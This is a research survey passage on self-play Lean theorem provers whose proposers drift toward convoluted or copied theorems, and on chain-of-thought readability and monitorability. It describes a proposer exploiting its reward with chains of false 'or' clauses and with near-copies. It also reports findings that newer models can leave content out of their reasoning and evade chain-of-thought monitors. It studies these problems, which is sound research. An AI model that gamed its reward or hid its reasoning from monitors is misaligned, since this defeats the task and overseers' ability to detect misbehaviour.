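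The study included one human reader, a doctoral student not involved in the work. The student rated whether the supervisor's comments were relevant to safety, useful to the agent and free of leaked solutions, but did not rate the tasks.

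## Self-Guided Self-Play: problem statements that grow convoluted over a long run

In R-Zero, an ambiguous question can be mistaken for a hard one. Formal mathematics prevents this because every symbol has a fixed definition and a program checks every proof. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a proposer's text can still deteriorate in this setting. After long training, the proposer wrote theorems that were exact but needlessly convoluted.

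Bailey and colleagues trained their system for about 200 rounds, and their results are the closest published measurement of self-written goals getting worse with training time. The system writes theorems for itself and then tries to prove them, so the theorems are goal descriptions, though they are in formal code and not English. The evidence about readability is indirect, because they report the length and structure of the theorems but no ratings by readers.

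### Three roles for one model

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that software can check every step. A theorem in Lean has premises and a conclusion, and the checker either accepts or rejects a proof of it.

Self-Guided Self-Play starts from 3,323 target theorems that the system should learn to prove. Most come from a large collection of competition problems that software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed problems that existing provers solved easily and those that appeared to be false.

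DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, plays three roles. The Solver writes proofs, the Conjecturer is the proposer and writes new theorems, and the Guide rates the new theorems. One round works as follows:

1. The Solver tries to prove each target eight times.
2. For each target that remains unsolved, the Conjecturer reads the target and writes one related theorem. Its prompt calls for something simpler that would help to prove the target, and rules out copies with renamed variables.
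3. The Solver tries to prove each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the attempts.
4. The Guide rates how relevant and how clean each new theorem is.
5. The Solver learns from its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved more than half the time. The Conjecturer learns to favour theorems that earned a high reward.

The Guide is a separate copy of the model. Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 ratings written by GPT-4.1 mini, so that it would reliably use the right format, and then froze it.

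### How the Guide scores a theorem

If *s* is the share of attempts in which the Solver proved a theorem, and *G* is the Guide's score, the Conjecturer's reward is

(1 − *s*) × *G*.

Harder theorems therefore earn more, within limits. A theorem that the Solver never proves earns nothing, and neither does one among the easiest 30 percent of the batch. The Guide's score is

*G* = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

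Relevance runs from 0 to 5. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises that the proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. Complexity concerns the conclusion and runs from 0 to 4. A single clear claim gets 0, and closely related alternatives joined by "or" get 2. Several unrelated alternatives get 3 or 4, as does nesting that obscures the main claim. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the total score to zero. The highest possible total is 8.

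Suppose the target is to prove that *n*⁵ − 5*n*³ + 4*n* is divisible by 120 for every whole number *n*. The Conjecturer writes three theorems, the Guide rates each 3 for relevance, and the Solver proves each in two of its eight attempts. The examples and ratings are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula.

| New theorem | Complexity | Redundant premise | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
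| *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 | 0 | No | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 4.5 |
| If *m* is positive, *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 or by 3 | 2 | Yes | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 2.25 |
| *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6, or *n* + 1 is prime, or *n*² = 2*n* + 7 | 3 or 4 | No | 0 | 0 |

Without the Guide, all three theorems would earn 0.75. All three are true because *n*³ − *n* is always divisible by 6, and the rest of the second and third theorems adds nothing.

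A moderately cluttered theorem can still earn a higher reward than a cleaner one if it is harder to prove. If the Solver proved the second theorem only once in eight attempts, that theorem would earn about 2.6, more than the 2.25 the first would earn if the Solver proved it five times in eight. A severely cluttered theorem can't make up for its clutter this way, because the Guide's score multiplies the difficulty term. Language Self-Play instead adds the quality score to the difficulty reward, so difficulty can make up for a low quality score.

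### Conclusions full of "or"

Bailey and colleagues also trained a version without the Guide, in which the Conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the Solver succeeded. After about 4 million model outputs, the Conjecturer began to produce many more theorems that the Solver could prove, and the conclusions of its theorems became long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10 percent of the target theorems have an "or" in their conclusion, but the share rose to nearly 100 percent among the Conjecturer's theorems. The average conclusion grew to almost ten times the usual length.

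This is structural drift, and it is likely to take the form of claims joined with "or". To prove "P or Q" in Lean, it is usually enough to prove one of the two. Suppose the Solver can always prove P, so the Conjecturer gets no reward for posing P alone. If the Conjecturer attaches three unrelated false claims with "or", and the Solver picks one of the four at random, the Solver succeeds a quarter of the time and the difficulty term rises to 0.75. The mathematics is no deeper than before, because the difficulty lies in finding P. As the Solver gets better at finding it, the Conjecturer has a reason to add more false claims. Bailey and colleagues describe the outcome as the Conjecturer exploiting its reward but don't explain this mechanism.

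The usual statistics would not have revealed the problem, because Lean accepted the proofs, the theorems were suitably hard, and the Solver had more theorems to train on than in the full system.

With the Guide, conclusions stayed close to those of the target theorems throughout, both in length and in the share containing "or". Length is the stronger evidence, because the Guide's instructions mention "or" repeatedly but never length. Both measures cover only conclusions, so premises could still have become longer or stranger. The Guide deducts just one point for redundant premises, however many there are.

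### Clarity and the solve rate

Bailey and colleagues measured progress by the share of targets the system had solved at least once. They fitted a curve to each version's results to estimate the share it would reach with unlimited training. The estimate was 67.1 percent with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it.

The difference is 1.6 points, but the fitted estimates are uncertain. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of the data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and they advise caution about any smaller difference. If the two estimates have independent errors of this size, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. Refitting also doesn't measure the variation between repeated training runs. However, the version with the Guide had solved more targets at every point during training. Keeping the theorems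 clean did not hurt performance and probably helped a little.

It is uncertain how much of this benefit comes from clarity, because removing the Guide removes its ratings of both relevance and complexity, and losing either could account for the difference. Relevance clearly matters. In another version, the Conjecturer had no Guide, saw no targets, and wrote theorems from any area of mathematics. It produced plenty of hard ones, but the system solved no more targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. A Guide that rated only complexity would separate the two effects, and other researchers could test this because the code is public.

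The full system did much better than training without self-play. It solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 targets that the best ordinary method never solved. It also overtook a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, nearly a hundred times its size, when that model had four attempts at each problem.

### A Conjecturer that does not learn

A simpler way to prevent the drift is to leave the Conjecturer untrained. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad mathematics, uses a fixed language model to write related problems. Bailey and colleagues tried a fixed Conjecturer without a Guide. Their system solved more targets than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but fewer than either version with a trained Conjecturer, including the one whose theorems had become convoluted.

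The reason seems to be that the Solver soon mastered everything the frozen Conjecturer tended to write, so each round produced fewer useful new theorems until little was left to practise on. Freezing the Conjecturer lowers the solve rate more here than removing the Guide does, so a designer who cared only about the solve rate would choose convoluted theorems over a frozen Conjecturer. Using the Guide avoids that choice but requires one extra rating per theorem.

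A frozen proposer can still produce new theorems for some time. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to write variations on theorems from 40 files of Lean's mathematical library. Each round's well-formed, new theorems became the starting material for the next, for up to 15 rounds. Of 12,289 theorems, 10,950 were well formed, 4,130 were also new, and 3,776 of those were too hard for a standard automatic proof method. For 25 of the files, the model was still producing new theorems when it reached the limit. However, new theorems are not necessarily useful practice, and 15 rounds is far fewer than 200. Onda and colleagues did not measure whether later theorems were harder to read.

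The pressure on the Conjecturer's text also depends on how the Solver learns. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with a different method, its attempts at each theorem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The Conjecturer earned no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from and stopped improving. Self-play then gave no advantage over training the Solver alone.

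### What the Guide might miss

Because the theorems are formal, a word can't change its meaning without anyone noticing, as "swordman" did in MiniRTS. A patient reader can always work out what the text requires, as with the reward programs in Habitats. That isn't guaranteed for tasks written in English, where the equivalent of a long chain of alternatives would also be harder to count.

Bailey and colleagues hope to extend the method beyond mathematics. For a robot, they imagine a language model that writes a goal in words, a second model that simulates the surroundings, and a third that assigns a reward based on the result. The third model would determine what the goal means in practice, as the learned judge does in IMAGINE, and the Conjecturer could learn to exploit its errors. The current Guide would offer little protection because it rates the wording of a goal, not whether the judge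 interprets it as a person would.

The Guide's instructions describe the failure they are meant to prevent. They mention "or" at three of the five levels of complexity, which suggests that people wrote them after reading an unguided Conjecturer's output. A Conjecturer under the same pressure could make an easy theorem hard in another way, such as by using huge numbers or obscure definitions, and someone would have to notice and revise the instructions. The Guide may also share the blind spots of the model it supervises, like the judge in Language Self-Play.

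Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the Solver improves. They suggest training the Guide too, for instance by teaching it to give high scores to theorems that were soon followed by a solution to their target. The Guide would then no longer be a fixed standard. If convoluted theorems happened to help the Solver, the Guide would learn to score them highly, and nothing else in the system would keep the text close to human mathematics. Because relevance and complexity enter the formula separately, designers could compromise by training the relevance rating and keeping the complexity rating frozen, although Bailey and colleagues do not propose this.

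### A theory of artificially complex theorems

The same problem had appeared in earlier systems. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained a conjecturer on theorems that the current prover could only just prove. STP solved 28.5 percent of a standard set of Lean problems, up from the previous best of 13.1 percent. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that STP needed hand-written filters to remove inelegant and artificially complicated theorems. It also reports that Minimo, a system that learned to prove theorems from scratch, wrote longer and more complicated conjectures instead of deeper ones. Onda and colleagues note that STP's theorems also clustered around a few topics despite diverse starting points.

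Chen and Li treat theorems as points in a network. Two theorems are linked if every prover of a given type succeeds about equally often on both. A conjecturer starts from known theorems and follows links at random. The prover attempts the theorems the conjecturer reaches and learns from its successes, and the process repeats.

They prove that the number of theorems the prover can handle grows exponentially if the network is well connected. After *t* rounds, it is at least a constant times

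[(1 − *ε*)/(1 − 1/(2*κ*²))]²ᵗ.

Here *ε* is the share of the training theorems that the prover fails to master, and *κ* describes how the theorems are linked. For any finite group of theorems, at least a fraction 1/*κ* of the links from its members must lead outside the group. If half the links lead out, *κ* is 2. With *ε* at 5 percent, the guaranteed number then grows by about 18 percent per round, or roughly fivefold in ten rounds.

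This growth may have little value, because the new theorems could all be closely related, such as ever more complicated pieces of arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems that lie within a few links of one the prover can already prove. Two provers may each be able to prove six theorems, but this count will be much lower for a prover whose six all come from the same part of the network.

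Chen and Li's improved conjecturer looks a few links ahead and favours steps that lead to different regions. Suppose the network consists of four tight clusters of 101 theorems, and each theorem has one link to each of the other three clusters. A random step leaves the cluster about 3 percent of the time, while a step by the improved conjecturer leaves it about 75 percent of the time. Chen and Li prove that the improved method spreads across the clusters faster in networks of this kind, and that its advantage increases with cluster size.

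The theory concerns variety, which Chen and Li believe is related to the problem of artificial complexity. It has no measure of clarity. The links depend only on how well provers do, and Chen and Li explicitly don't require the links to make sense to a person. A conjecturer could reach many regions of the network and describe each in a way that nobody can follow. The work is purely mathematical, and its conjecturer does not adapt to the current prover, whereas the drift in Self-Guided Self-Play came from that adaptation.

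### CompassPlay: a proposer that learned to copy

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same 3,323 targets but a different reward. The Solver can learn different things from two equally hard theorems, so CompassPlay estimates what it would learn from each. It computes the direction in which learning from a proof of the new theorem would change the Solver's weights, then compares it with the direction for a reference proof. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

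In the Lean experiments, the proposer received a theorem that the Solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to repeat the theorem. By round 75, 96 percent of the proposer's eligible theorems shared more than 80 percent of their symbols and words with the one it had received. In a closer check at round 39, 77.5 percent were identical to it apart from names and spacing. These goals were as readable as the originals but contained almost nothing new.

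Self-Guided Self-Play is less exposed to this shortcut because its Conjecturer is given only unsolved targets, and a copy of a theorem that the Solver can't prove would usually get no reward. CompassPlay's programming experiments avoided the shortcut because the proposer was never given the reference problems.

To stop the copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − *J*, so an exact copy received no reward. *J* is the number of distinct symbols and words that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5 percent from round 60 to round 150. By the end, the system had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for a proposer rewarded only for difficulty, and it had reached that lower total with 40 percent less computing time. The researchers ran each method only once, so the 21-target difference could be due to chance.

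The new factor pushes the proposer away from the wording of an existing theorem, which is the opposite of what an anchor does. It could also reward padding. If a theorem contains 20 different symbols and words, and the proposer repeats it with an unrelated alternative that adds 20 more, *J* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the copy earns half the full novelty reward. The comparison of learning directions might discourage this, since a proof that must handle the extra clause may teach something slightly different. *CompassPlay* reports how many theorems were copies but not how long or complicated the others became.

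## Reasoning text under reinforcement learning: does readability cost performance?

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. Results about it apply to goal descriptions only by analogy, because it isn't a goal and no other model has to act on it. They are relevant because the strongest claims that readability reduces performance are about this kind of text. In Self-Guided Self-Play, keeping the theorems clean was associated with a slightly higher solve rate. Sullivan and Koller argue that for reasoning models, by contrast, any limit on language drift must also limit performance.

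### Two languages in one chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone on questions with checkable answers. The model received reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers, but not for its wording. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single answer.

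The training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty could slow the model's movement but not keep it near its starting point.

For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a reward for consistent language:

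words in the target language / all words.

A chain of thought with 80 English words and 20 Chinese ones would earn an extra reward of 0.8 if the target language is English. To measure the effect of this reward on performance, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The language stayed consistent with the reward but became steadily more mixed without it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores.

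Sullivan and Koller cite this as evidence that readability harms performance, but it is one small loss on one of two benchmarks. The reward measures which language the words belong to, not whether they make sense, so "On the table table table table" would get the full reward. And as Sullivan and Koller point out, bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, so it is unclear how much of the mixing counts as drift.

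### Gibberish that depended on the host

Jose (2025) reported more extreme cases in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, where some reasoning models wrote passages that looked like nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. Removing these passages considerably lowered performance, so the models seemed to be using them.

Part of this result did not replicate. Several companies host DeepSeek-R1 on their own servers, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with another host, Novita. Both tests used 100 difficult science questions with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was.

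| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts graded 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The same model was both clearer and more accurate on Novita, which suggests that Targon's setup had damaged it. Jose called the repeat convincing and conceded that the paper's evidence doesn't support some of its claims, but still thinks the models benefited somewhat from the illegible passages. That could be true even if the setup was at fault, since gibberish might help a model more than stopping early but less than clear reasoning. In a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall correlation between legibility and correct answers.

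Sullivan and Koller also give examples that don't depend on this experiment. They quote GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which "Ear illusions." stands as a complete sentence. A milder example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge.

### Drift as a distance from human language

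Sullivan and Koller treat a model π as a probability distribution. Given a question *x*, it produces a pair (*z*, *y*), where *z* is the reasoning and *y* is the answer. P is the unknown distribution of what people would write. Language drift is then the expected KL divergence

LD(π) = E[KL(P(*z*, *y* | *x*) ‖ π(*z*, *y* | *x*))],

averaged over the questions people ask. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

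The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so the expected reward R(π) is the average probability of the correct answer:

R(π) = E[π(*y* | *x*)], with π(*y* | *x*) = Σ π(*z* | *x*) π(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The sum runs over every possible chain of thought, readable or not.

In the proofs, a reinforcement learning run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. A supervised run is any sequence of models whose fit to a fixed distribution of example texts never gets worse. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems:

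- **Reinforcement learning on answers allows unlimited drift.** For any starting model, the supremum (least upper bound) of LD(π) over all possible runs is infinite.
- **Supervised training allows only limited drift.** For any starting model and distribution of examples, there is a finite number *γ* such that LD(π) ≤ *γ* throughout every run.
- **Any limit on drift lowers the best attainable reward.** For every limit *ε* there is a looser limit *δ* > *ε* such that the highest R(π) with LD(π) ≤ *δ* exceeds the highest R(π) with LD(π) ≤ *ε*.

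The proof that drift can be unlimited uses a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer, but only after the chain of thought that people are least likely to write. The proof blends this model with the starting model, which gets a weight of 1/(*n* + 1). As *n* grows, the reward never drops below its starting value, while the probability of ordinary reasoning shrinks towards zero and drift grows without limit.

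This shows that the reward does nothing to prevent drift, but it doesn't show that training will cause it. Sullivan and Koller say so clearly, and cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

The limit for supervised training is also a weak guarantee of readability. The value of *γ* in the proof depends on how much more common a text can be among people than among the training examples. If even one text is a million times as common among people, this *γ* is at least about a million nats. The theorem also doesn't require the examples to be readable. It would hold even if they were mostly gibberish, and training on them would teach the model to write gibberish.

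### Drift without any change in wording

The claim that readability reduces reward rests on the last theorem. Its proof starts from the best model, which always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, to which this model assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite. Any model within a finite drift limit must therefore have a lower reward. Blending in a little of the best model raises the reward, but must also push the drift over the limit.

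The argument works even if no word of the reasoning changes, because LD covers answers as well as reasoning. It can be split into two parts:

LD(π) = drift in the reasoning + drift in the answers that follow it.

Take a yes-or-no question that people answer correctly 60 percent of the time, whatever reasoning they have written. If a model copies their reasoning exactly but answers correctly with probability *a*, the first part is zero and the second is

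0.6 ln(0.6/*a*) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − *a*)).

The table compares models of this kind with models that write a lot of gibberish.

| Model | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| Human wording, 60% correct | 0 |
| Human wording, 99% correct | 1.2 |
| Human wording, 99.99% correct | 3.0 |
| Half human reasoning and answers, half gibberish | at most 0.69 |
| One tenth human reasoning and answers, nine tenths gibberish | at most 2.3 |

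The half-gibberish model scores so low because it gives everything people write at least half its usual probability. The ratio inside the logarithm is never more than 2, so the score is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A limit of 1 nat would therefore allow this model but rule out one that writes exactly like a person and is right 99 percent of the time.

The theorem would not hold if drift were measured on the reasoning alone, because a model could copy human reasoning exactly, with zero drift, and still get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward. The theorem therefore does not show that readable wording reduces reward.

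It also doesn't show how large any loss in performance would be. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steeply reward rises with drift, and that some tasks probably need very little drift. In the example, a limit of 1.2 nats lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and a limit of 3.0 nats lowers it by about a hundredth of a point.

### The reply about hard tasks

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They concede that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it is still language drift. On a task that people struggle to solve, most human reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A model that kept this reasoning but answered correctly would be writing faulty arguments followed by correct answers, so the text would no longer mean what it used to.

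This point is reasonable for the human-wording models in the table. Someone who read their reasoning would often expect the wrong answer. But this mismatch might also mean that the models ignore what they write, in which case the words haven't acquired a new meaning.

When a task is hard, correct reasoning in plain language also counts as drift under the definition, because people rarely produce it. For example, a clear proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades would be very far from what people usually write about the problem, yet a competent reader could follow it. The definition doesn't distinguish this kind of novelty from a private code. Hard tasks may well require models to move away from typical human reasoning, but that doesn't mean they require reasoning people can't read.

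### Thirty training runs on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller expect drift when a model has to discover new behaviour to earn reward, but little drift when training only makes the model use an existing skill more reliably, which they call behaviour sharpening.

They tested this on school-level math word problems, using Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion parameters each and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They trained each model separately by reinforcement learning on final answers and by supervised training on worked solutions, repeating each combination five times for a total of 30 runs.

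The untrained models didn't stop after answering a question, but went on to invent and answer more. Only the last answer counted, so a model could improve just by learning to stop. Qwen's first answer was correct 41 percent of the time and its last answer 20 percent. The figures were 6 and 2 percent for Llama, and 2 and 1 percent for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had much less to gain from stopping because their first answers were rarely correct.

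In the first readability test, three outside models guessed each answer from part of the reasoning. In the second, the other four runs of the same model with the same training method did the guessing. The gaps in the table compare reinforcement learning with supervised training across all the cut-off points. A negative gap means the text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
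|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Gap with outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gap with other runs as readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made text from Llama and Gemma harder for outsiders to follow, but not text from Qwen, as Sullivan and Koller had predicted. In one example, a Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. Gemma drifted less than Llama, perhaps because it succeeded so rarely that it had little reward to learn from.

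The Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble reading each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, apparently because they had drifted in different directions, much as separately trained pairs settle on different levers. Sullivan and Koller warn that a model may therefore be a poor monitor of another model's reasoning even if both were trained on the same tasks.

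This second test is harder to interpret because the training method changes the reader as well as the writer. A model that is bad at solving problems may also be bad at guessing where another model's solution leads. In all three cases, the training method that produced more accurate models also produced models that read each other better. Comparing models of similar accuracy reduces this problem, and in each case the same method's models still read each other better.

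Three models are too few to establish that new tasks cause drift, since Qwen differs from the other two in many ways. The experiment also compares two training methods rather than one model before and after training. Worked solutions may have made the supervised models' text unusually clear, which would explain part of the gap.

The results show no sign that readability reduces accuracy. With Llama and Gemma, the more readable models were also more accurate. With Qwen, reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than supervised training did and left readability about the same. But supervised training needs worked solutions, and Sullivan and Koller point out that these are hard to obtain for the novel tasks that would advance the best models.

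Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used small models and a single set of problems, and that the drift was much milder than in the GPT-5 example. They haven't tested the theorem about reward experimentally, but plan to.

### Rewarding reasoning that others can follow

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off more directly in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. They trained Qwen3 and Phi-4, each with about 14 billion parameters. The model being trained, called the speaker, answers a question. The researchers cut off its reasoning after 25, 50 and 75 percent, and three listener models continue from each fragment. The speaker earns a point whenever a listener reaches the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

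They compared this reward with a reward for correct answers and with two combinations. One adds the two rewards. The other, called REMUL, first trains the speaker to be easy to follow, then uses supervised training on the correct answers without directly training the reasoning text.

The table averages accuracy over four sets of reasoning problems. The last column covers questions to which the researchers added a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. Qwen3 sometimes changed its answer after seeing the hint, and the column gives the share of those cases in which it acknowledged the hint as the reason.

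| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Phi-4 accuracy | Qwen3 acknowledges hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% | 65.9% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Easy to follow only | 48.1% | 49.3% | 69.9% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 50.6% | 63.7% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Training only for reasoning that others could follow lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Adding that reward to the one for correct answers worked badly, which Sivakumaran and colleagues attribute to a conflict between the two rewards. REMUL kept a little under two thirds of the accuracy improvement with Qwen3 and a little under half with Phi-4, ending 1 to 1.6 points below training on correct answers alone. It also made the reasoning more direct and improved its clarity ratings.

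This suggests that keeping reasoning readable lowers performance slightly, by an amount that depends heavily on the training method. The estimate is rough because two of the four sets contained only 120 and 202 questions. The listeners are also language models, and each speaker has one listener from its own model family, so text could be scored as clear because the models share a habit, even if a person would find it confusing.

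Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor, for example by compressing it. Monitoring improved in all three.

Their measure, mutual information, does not depend on what words normally mean. In the swapped-button game, "push blue" perfectly predicts the executor's action, because the executor always responds by pushing the red button. An objective based on mutual information therefore wouldn't correct a swapped meaning by itself.

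Readable reasoning can also be less informative than it looks, because it may be hard to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought changed the model's chance of a correct answer. They then trained a model to recognize the important steps from the text. Training helped a great deal on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but on chains that ended in a correct answer, the model was still far from the best possible score.

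### Frontier models at the end of 2026

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that more reinforcement learning could make models drift away from legible reasoning. Later that year, Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time had not substantially reduced monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect things such as harmful intent from what a model writes and does.

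Later evidence is less favourable. In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined two indirect signs of low monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase the second. They call these measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

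The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems without written working than earlier ones could, and that they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, also reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

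Most of this evidence concerns reasoning that is missing or incomplete, not reasoning in a strange language. A model can write flawless English and still omit the important part, just as "Mike has a hat" omitted what distinguished the two pictures. Rewarding plain wording would do little to prevent such omissions.

### What carries over to goals

The theorem about unlimited drift applies to any text whose wording doesn't affect the reward. A goal that an agent writes for itself nearly meets this condition if the same model carries it out and only the result affects the reward. The theorem applies less well when a fixed program or frozen model judges the attempt against the description, because changing what the words mean can then reduce the reward. Even so, a frozen judge would not prevent structural drift in wording that it still interprets correctly.

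The theorem about reward also applies here, and it is an equally weak guide to readability. People sometimes set themselves impossible goals. An agent that never did so would give some human goals zero probability, so its drift would be infinite by this definition, even if it wrote every goal in perfect English. Limiting this kind of drift would force the agent to keep proposing some impossible goals.

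If drift does arise when models must discover new behaviour, agents that set their own goals are particularly prone to it, because they seek out tasks they can't yet do. But the evidence comes from small models whose reward depended on a final answer, and it may not apply to goals, which have no correct answer to converge on.

Requiring readable text may also reduce performance less for goals than for chains of thought. A model uses a chain of thought to work out an answer, sometimes over thousands of words, so rules about its wording can interfere with the reasoning. A goal is often a single sentence, and an agent that has to state it plainly can still reason about it in whatever form works best. Consistent with this, seeded iterated learning kept short English messages close to their original quality without lowering the task score. No study appears to have measured how readability requirements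 for an autotelic agent's goals affect its performance, but the listener test could be adapted to do so. Several models that had no part in the training would each pursue the same goal description, and the agent would earn reward when they brought about the outcome it had intended.
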